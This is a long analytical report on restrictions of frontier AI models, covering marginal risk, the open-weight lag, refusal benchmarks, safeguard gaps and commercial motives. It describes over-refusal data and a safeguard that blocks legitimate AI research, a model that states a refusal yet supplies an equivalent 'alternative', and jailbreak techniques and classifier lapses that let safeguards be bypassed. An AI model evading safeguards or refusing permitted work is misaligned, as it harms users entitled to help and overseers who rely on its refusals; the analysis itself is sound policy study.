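The government has kept its influence over releases since July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers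 and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other governments.

An allied government that wants to test a US model, or a hospital abroad that relies on one, therefore depends on decisions by the developer and US officials but has little say in them. Congress could set criteria and a right of appeal, which would protect both developers and foreign users. Without such a law, the government can send another letter at any time. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, sees export controls as a way to rein in AI companies in general.

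## What restriction achieves when other models are available

US officials can delay an American model, and its developer can block requests to it, but neither controls what other companies offer. Someone Claude refuses to help can try another company's chatbot, or download an open-weight model and run it without classifiers. A restriction therefore keeps help from a malicious user only to the extent that the alternatives are worse.

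### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm that one model adds, given the other models and tools available. If H(A) is the expected harm when people have the models and tools in set A, the marginal risk of adding model m is H(A with m) − H(A). Restricting m prevents at most that much added harm. If A already contains an equally capable unrestricted model, the difference is close to zero, however dangerous m would be on its own.

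The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses marginal risk as a way to assess open-weight releases, but warns that small increases can add up. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10 percent together multiply it by about 2.6. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

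Which model to compare Fable with depends on the request. A virologist's dual-use question goes to Opus 5, so the safeguard withholds only the help Fable could give beyond what Opus 5 provides. Open-weight models matter here only where they are better than Opus 5. A question that clearly points to a weapon should get no answer from either model, because Anthropic's older, narrower classifiers cover its other leading models too. The best alternative is then probably an open-weight model, and the safeguard withholds all the help Fable could give beyond what that model provides.

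Dozens of life scientists used the covert service that Anthropic discovered, although they could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. This suggests that they found the restricted models better, or at least more convenient.

### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose a developer restricts a leading model, and an unrestricted model of equal ability appears six months later. A group needs 12 months to finish a harmful project with the leading model, or 24 months with the best unrestricted model available at the start. Under the restriction, the group works at half speed for six months and completes a quarter of the project, then switches to the new model and finishes the rest in nine months. The project takes 15 months instead of 12, so the restriction delays it by three months.

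If the older model were useless, the group would have to wait for the new one and would finish in month 18. The restriction can therefore delay the group by at most six months, unless the group gives up while waiting.

A delay like this can still be valuable. Suppose open access to this level of ability would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe once every 100 years on average. Delaying that access by half a year avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion. A developer that also restricts its later models keeps malicious users about six months behind the frontier for as long as the gap lasts.

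### The gap to open-weight models

Testers often measure the gap by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, use an index of general ability that the research organization Epoch AI compiles. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in hacking ability, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

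| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (Z.ai) | About 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |

The trend is unclear. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap has grown slightly from three months in October 2025, while AISI's has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's scores also have wide margins of error. The plausible range for the score of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, overlaps the range for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week.

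The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. Models with similar scores on exam questions can differ widely on long, unfamiliar work, which is closer to what a weapons team would need.

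Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, one of equal general ability would be due between October 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because the newest closed models have improved unusually fast. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

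There is less evidence on biology. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model released less than four months earlier.

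The most direct comparison for 2026 comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, which placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology and hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This fits the general estimates, so four to eight months is a reasonable guess for the lag in biology too. The lag is probably shorter for single questions and longer for whole research projects.

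Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from switching to another model. According to AISI, a long hacking exercise costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What refusal tests measure

An open-weight model that refused as reliably as Claude would be less useful to a malicious user, at least until someone altered it. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which complied with 94 percent of malicious requests in CAISI's test, dates from 2025.

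CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is more mixed. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, and it tested the US models with their public safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, both when CAISI made them plainly and when it used the most effective of 30 public bypass techniques. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than US models.

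A larger biology test compared 52 models from ten developers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes how 15 experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts in three groups:

- **High risk (249 prompts).** Models should refuse these for everyone.
- **Dual-use research (149 prompts).** Models should answer these only for verified researchers.
- **Harmless biology (144 prompts).** Models should always answer these, although some are close to the boundary.

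The most cautious model refused almost all of the high-risk and dual-use prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10 percent. No open-weight model refused even half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest rate was 75 percent. The over-cautious models mostly refused harmless prompts near the boundary.

Stronger safeguards can block more dangerous questions without blocking more harmless ones. When Google added blocks to its API, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 percent, and it answered as many harmless prompts as before. This supports the view that developers can make some safeguards more precise, although the test counts dual-use research questions as ones that models should not answer for the general public.

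All these rates measure how readily a model answers, not how much uplift it gives, and a weak model that answers everything may give none. CAISI notes that its biology test assesses compliance and detail, "not accuracy", so a detailed wrong answer counts the same as a detailed correct one.

A model that refuses more often can also be more capable. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on questions about practical work with dangerous human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of the same questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 did on those it answered, though these may have been the easier ones. A model can also refuse and still help. In one planning task, the early GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run, then sometimes offered an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements.

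For open-weight models, the refusal rate matters even less, because users can remove the refusals. SecureBio concludes that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. That holds for abilities that open-weight models already have. But SecureBio also puts closed models about four months ahead, and during those months their safeguards can still block access to abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

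### Gaps in the safeguards' coverage

A restriction can also fail on the restricted model itself. Anthropic concedes that a determined state might get Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. The company has also left gaps that took much less effort to exploit, including an 11-month lapse in classifier coverage on its human feedback platforms that affected around 133 million exchanges.

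According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nobody could find misuse without going back to the raw conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the users. Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled people CB-1 describes.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent in that period for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. This result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognized disguised requests, which are also the hardest for a classifier to catch. Anthropic concluded that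 other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

In April 2026, Anthropic also learned that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biology classifiers that block requests. Nobody stole the weights, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

The general public could not use either gap, so the safeguards still applied to most of the people they were meant to stop. But a small gap in a leading model's safeguards can matter more than a freely available older model, because it can give malicious users abilities they cannot yet get elsewhere.

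### Whether developers may relax their safeguards

If rivals offer the same help without safeguards, a developer has less reason to keep its own. Anthropic partly accepted this argument in the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI development moves. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

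Under the February policy, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including the classifiers. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced groups could reliably bypass safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. But Anthropic plans only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, so it does not promise to meet, by itself, the standard that would stop the most capable adversaries.

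Anthropic has also since changed its threshold for novel weapons. In February, it covered models that could "significantly help" such groups, whereas the new threshold, CB-2, requires a model to functionally replace scarce expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. Those models could therefore have met the February threshold.

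The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm that this had happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

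A rival's weak safeguards give a developer good reason to relax its own only if the rival's model is as capable at the task in question. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies similar reasoning to open-weight releases, recommending the strictest checks for models beyond the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. A closed developer could loosen the safeguards on an older model once open-weight models match it in biology. It could restore them if it turned out to be wrong, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

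### Whether the delay helps defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In cybersecurity, organizations with access to a restricted model can find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable one. Open-weight developers can also provide some delay. In August, Z.ai postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, but users can remove many such controls from an open-weight model. The delay would therefore do more good if defenders could use the model in the meantime.

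A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but biological defenses such as vaccine factories or a national system for detecting outbreaks take years to build. Four to eight months is long enough for smaller steps, such as tightening the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic's February policy also includes a plan to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and advise policymakers on early detection and response. The advice would help only if governments acted on it before an equally capable unrestricted model appeared.

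Scientists who work on defenses also need access to the restricted model. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program 11 weeks after releasing Fable 5. If an equally capable open-weight model takes four to eight months to appear, those 11 weeks were between a third and two-thirds of the time defenders had.

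## Whether the restrictions serve commercial interests

On 1 June 2026, eight days before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, an early step toward selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that public ownership will test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

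Critics of the restrictions make three charges, often in the same sentence:

- **Commercial motive.** Anthropic restricts its models to make money or keep its lead.
- **Anticompetitive effect.** The restrictions weaken competition, whatever Anthropic intends.
- **Pretext.** The safety reason would not justify the restriction by itself.

Any of these charges can be true without the others. A company might block weapons questions only to protect its reputation, and the block would still be worthwhile. It might also sincerely fear careless rivals and still harm careful ones. To judge motive, we can look at what a company gives up for the restrictions and at its internal documents. To judge effect, we can look at what competitors can still buy. Judging whether the safety reason is good enough requires examining the danger itself.

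### What a mixed motive proves

A commercial motive does not refute a safety argument. An airline profits from maintaining its planes because it would lose customers after a crash, but the planes still need maintenance.

A profit motive makes a company's announcement weaker evidence that a restriction is necessary. Suppose a restriction is as likely to be necessary as not. If a company with nothing to gain would announce it in 90 percent of the cases where it is necessary and 10 percent of the cases where it isn't, the announcement raises the probability that it is necessary from 50 to 90 percent. A company that profits from the restriction might announce it in the same 90 percent of cases where it is necessary, but in 60 percent of the cases where it isn't. Its announcement then raises the probability only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require further evidence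 that is six times as likely to exist if the restriction is necessary as if it isn't, preferably from someone who does not profit.

The timing of the stock-market filing adds little evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic had already published its concern about speeding up other developers in February, and it had an interest in holding back rivals long before it planned to sell shares. The launch also angered many AI researchers, which was unlikely to impress investors.

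### The contract ban on competing models

The most clearly commercial restriction is the ban in Anthropic's terms on customers using Claude to develop competing models. It predates the safeguard on frontier LLM development, which the system card presented partly as a way to enforce the ban. OpenAI's terms have long contained a similar ban.

The contract ban depends on whether a customer competes with Anthropic, so it covers a rival with excellent safeguards but not a careless company whose product doesn't compete. A rule designed only for safety would apply to careless developers and exempt careful ones. The classifier fits a safety purpose somewhat better because it responds to the task, but it also applies to careful developers.

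The ban may also reach far beyond language models. The blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the terms forbid building products that compete with Anthropic's services, which keep expanding. Harvey and Legora sell legal software built on Claude that now competes with the legal features of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general work agent. A software company can't know which of its products will count as competing next year, because that depends on what Anthropic decides to sell.

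The post also warns that Anthropic could secretly weaken Claude for such customers. There is no sign that it has, and the current safeguard covers only frontier LLM development and notifies users when it intervenes. But the uncertainty about the contract hurts companies that build on Claude, and the danger of weapons or careless AI development does not justify a ban on competing legal software.

### The critics' arguments

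The hidden first version of the safeguard on frontier LLM development provoked most of the criticism. Dean Ball, whom Goldman quotes, complained mainly about credibility. He said the episode had strengthened the argument that safety is a pretext for monopoly, though he did not say the argument was true. People who find that argument convincing may come to doubt Anthropic's warnings about weapons too.

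Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, objects to the power platforms have over the people who build on them. He considers Fable's limits on hacking and biological weapons well justified. But he asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding people to use its search engine to research rival ones. He adds that Anthropic benefited from open research, including the Google Brain paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also thinks sudden rule changes make developers doubt whether they can rely on any single supplier.

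Ng's comparison works well against the contract ban, which resembles the rules he imagines. It is weaker against the safeguard, because nobody claims that a word processor could help a careless company build something catastrophic. If Anthropic is right about that danger, the comparison fails, so Ng also has to show that the danger is small or that the safeguard does little to reduce it.

Jeremy Howard objects that Anthropic keeps for itself the research use it limits for others, an objection that applies even if the danger is real. He does not want to slow AI's improvement of itself and would prefer to open the process to as many people as possible. Willison quotes him as arguing that, to be consistent, a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model "should ensure [its] org can't use it". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that, days before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic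 said the world should have the option to slow AI development, but that it would not pause alone because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

Writing in Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert saw a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He suspects that Anthropic could fully protect Claude's reasoning from distillers only by making the model less intelligent and therefore less valuable. If so, asking the government to act against Chinese laboratories would hurt Anthropic's business less than solving the problem itself. Lambert presents this as a guess. Even if he is right, distillation could still be harmful, but Anthropic may be trying to pass the cost of preventing it on to others.

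The robotwave newsletter post *AI Waves 13* makes the charge more bluntly, claiming that the distillation filter "protects the business, not the public". But if copying spreads dangerous abilities to models without safeguards, preventing it protects both. How much it protects the public is uncertain, though, while the benefit to Anthropic's business is obvious.

### Sincere beliefs that are good for business

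Ben Thompson, who analyzes technology companies, doubts that Anthropic is being cynical. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he describes three pressures on the company. The first is economic. Developers lose billions of dollars building models that Chinese laboratories distill into cheap or free alternatives, so they need to sell directly to users, who are less likely to leave than software companies that can switch models. The second is the need for records of real use to improve their models, which Thompson thinks is a major reason for their generous subscriptions. He cites an estimate that a $200 Claude plan buys $8,000 worth of use. The third pushes Anthropic toward power, and he takes the hidden safeguard as a sign that the company thinks nobody else should build frontier models.

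Anthropic has a safety reason for a policy that serves each of these interests. Thompson believes people find the reasons persuasive because the company's leaders believe them. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which describes its self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right. But he fears such confidence more in a company building superintelligence than in one that makes phones.

If Thompson is right, looking for proof of bad faith is a waste of time. A sincere company can still overlook evidence against a policy that suits it, and its employees may be less likely to object to that policy than to an openly selfish one.

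So far, the evidence is against one of Thompson's predictions. He expected that if customers accepted Fable's 30-day data retention, which Anthropic had defended on safety grounds, the company would eventually find a reason to train on the data. He also complained that Anthropic had not taken steps such as storing the data with a third party. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud. This may have been a response to commercial pressure, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for the company's slower growth that summer.

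Thompson's claim about power also goes too far. A company can refuse to help its competitors without believing they should not exist, and Thompson himself doesn't fault Anthropic for refusing.

### Which competitors the restrictions hurt

OpenAI and Google can use their own leading models for research, so Anthropic's safeguard on frontier LLM development hardly affects them. A startup or university without a leading model has to buy access to one. The safeguard therefore mainly affects companies that might become competitors later, which is the strongest version of the charge that the restrictions limit competition. This charge resembles Tian Feng's complaint that Anthropic is kicking away the ladder, but it concerns honest customers in California as well as distillers in China.

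For now the effect is probably small. Opus 5 is close to Fable in ordinary engineering, and a startup can try other companies' models. The effect would be much larger if every leading developer withheld the same help, because followers would have no good alternative. The restrictions may also create competition. Lambert wrote that they had motivated his colleagues who build open models, and Ng expects governments and businesses to invest in alternatives that no US company can switch off.

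### Anthropic's replies

Amodei answers the charge about motive by saying that Anthropic has to succeed commercially to make the rest of the industry safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

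Some evidence supports that last claim. Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost federal business as a result. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the continuing dispute, a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain label in September. The ownership ban also turns away paying customers. However, *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic warns investors that future US rules could restrict sales to China-linked customers anyway, so some of that revenue was already at risk.

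In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, credits Anthropic with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice but calls other decisions deeply disappointing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that the Race to the Top also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. If even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

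Anthropic can also point to its legal form. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and the goal of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. The board can therefore accept losses for safety, but it doesn't have to in any particular case. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At the price range in the November filing, the company would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion from the sale before expenses.

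### What competition law would ask

Under US law, a court would first ask whether Anthropic has monopoly power. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market, and Anthropic faces strong competitors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter, which suggests that customers can switch.

Even a monopolist may usually choose its customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The Court left room for exceptions such as *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival without a good business reason. A rival suing Anthropic would have trouble showing that this exception applies, because Anthropic still sells it access to Opus and can give both safety and business reasons for withholding Fable. A US lawsuit over the safeguard alone would therefore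 probably fail, though the safeguard could still be unwise.

European law gives less weight to a dominant company's own view of safety. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, had made it difficult for customers to use other manufacturers' nails and argued that those nails were dangerous. A European court rejected this defense in 1991, reasoning that public authorities enforce safety laws and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers unsafe. Anthropic could reply that no authority yet decides who may get a model's help with frontier AI development. The case would also be relevant only if Anthropic were dominant.

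An agreement among developers would be harder to defend under antitrust law than a restriction one developer adopted alone. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to deny smaller companies help with AI research, they could expect a court to reject a similar safety defense unless a law authorized the agreement.

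### The commitments of November 2026

The best evidence against a purely commercial motive came after the share sale. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful.

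*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the November announcement of the delay as a follow-up to Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development. Anthropic had given investors a different impression in its October prospectus. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, that its core plan was to have AI build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this plan failed. The November delay went further toward slowing down than Mowshowitz's reading suggested.

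The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's motive than of any benefit to the world. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A six-week delay at one company can have such a small effect because its rivals keep working and Anthropic itself continues research on a smaller scale. By continuing that research, Anthropic also gives up less than it would by stopping completely.

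The 14-day wait partly addresses Howard's criticism, since it is the first of these measures to restrict Anthropic's own use of its best models for research. But Lambert estimated that Fable 5 had been finished for more than two months before the public could use it. If the next model were held for a similar time, Anthropic's researchers would wait only two weeks and then have it to themselves for at least six more. After its release, the safeguard on frontier LLM development would still apply to outsiders if Anthropic kept it in place.

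The pause on releases has a similar drawback. Anthropic keeps new abilities away from malicious users and gives up sales, but it can still use the unreleased models internally. From Howard's point of view, that makes the imbalance worse.

### The November statement

Twelve days before those commitments, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, using safety branding to win over investors and the public, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) adds that the company is trying to consolidate power.

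Much of this criticism has some support. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus fits the charge that Anthropic is racing, and in February the company replaced its earlier promise to keep risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The charge that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is less fair, because it published the new policy.

The evidence on regulation is mixed. Mowshowitz found that a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. But in his November essay, Amodei called for a federal law that would let states go further in most areas and leave AI companies' liability intact. That position is harder to call self-serving, although defending it in negotiations would be harder than announcing it in an essay.

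Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Nate Soares, who also signed, heads an institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Wolf's business interest doesn't show that the statement is wrong, just as Anthropic's doesn't show that its safeguards are unjustified. But people who want such different policies can agree that Anthropic is untrustworthy without agreeing on what it should do. The statement also doesn't mention the limits on weapons help, which a signatory could consistently support.

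### Five tests

Five questions help separate the restrictions that depend heavily on trust in Anthropic from those that do not. The table applies these questions to the restrictions as of early December 2026.

| Test | Weapons safeguards | Distillation safeguard | Safeguard on frontier LLM development | Ownership ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cost Anthropic revenue? | Yes, when scientists leave or buy less | Some, but it also protects sales | Very little | Yes, all sales to the companies it bars |
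| Does it bind Anthropic too? | Not fully, since its own scientists use Mythos | No | No, apart from the separate 14-day wait | No, it covers customers but not investors |
| Is it as narrow as it could be? | No, it still blocks much legitimate research | Nearly, though it may catch academics | No, it has no exemption for careful developers or academics | No, it would bar even a game studio |
| Is it disclosed? | Yes, except for detection rates | Yes, except for detection methods | Yes, since 11 June | Yes |
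| Can outsiders check the reason? | Partly, through trials and independent tests | Partly, through reports from other companies and US agencies | Very little | Partly, since the relevant laws are public |

The cost of a restriction is useful but inconclusive evidence of a company's motive, because a company can lose money now to earn more later. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit its revenue. Even an expensive safeguard may therefore be partly an investment in the company's reputation.

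The weapons safeguards also have a commercial side, since Anthropic's own drug researchers can use Mythos for work that Fable passes to Opus 5 when an outside biologist requests it. But the case for these safeguards depends less on Anthropic's word than the case for the other restrictions, because independent researchers have tested how much models help with biology, and other developers block similar requests. Ng and Lambert criticize the limits on AI research, but both accept Anthropic's right to impose limits on biology.

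Of the restrictions, the safeguard on frontier LLM development is the most open to the charge that it serves commercial interests. Anthropic expected the first version to affect very little traffic, so the company gives up few sales, and the people blocked include possible competitors. As mkotlikov points out, nobody outside the company could check that estimate, which measures how often the safeguard intervenes, not how often it is wrong. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the switch to visible blocking but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. A less drastic remedy would be to exempt academics and developers who can show that they have good safeguards. Refusing to exempt them would make the charge of pretext much stronger.

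In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier objects more generally that competing companies keep their safety tradeoffs secret and ask the public to trust them. He calls for public funding of open models. Such models would give people an alternative to Anthropic, but they wouldn't reveal whether Anthropic's classifiers are fair.

Outside evaluators could check whose requests Anthropic's safeguard on frontier LLM development flags. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. They could randomly sample the flagged requests and count how many came from companies building frontier models with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. If most came from students, open-model researchers and small startups, the safeguard would be doing little of what Anthropic says it is for.
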